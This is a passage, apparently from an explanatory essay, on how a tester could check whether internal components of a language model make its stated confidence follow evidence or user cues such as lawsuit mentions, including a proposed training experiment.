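However, finding opposing components in a model doesn't prove that its confidence fails to follow the evidence. Model A might have one component that raises confidence when a source supports the answer and another that lowers it when a source disagrees. Removing either would change its stated confidence, even though both respond to evidence. The tester therefore also needs to measure how each component responds to the prompts. If a component becomes more active when a user mentions a lawsuit but doesn't change when the station notice appears, it is responding to the user's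 cue rather than the evidence.

Even then, the component might not come from a company's fear of being sued. People write more cautiously when lawyers are involved, and a model could learn that from ordinary text. A sentence about a lawsuit also differs from the penalties a developer applied in training. The most direct test would be to train copies of one model under rewards that differ only in how heavily they penalise confident errors, and check whether the component that lowers confidence grows with the penalty. Outsiders can try this on small open models, but only the company has the training process and internal activations needed to test a commercial chatbot.
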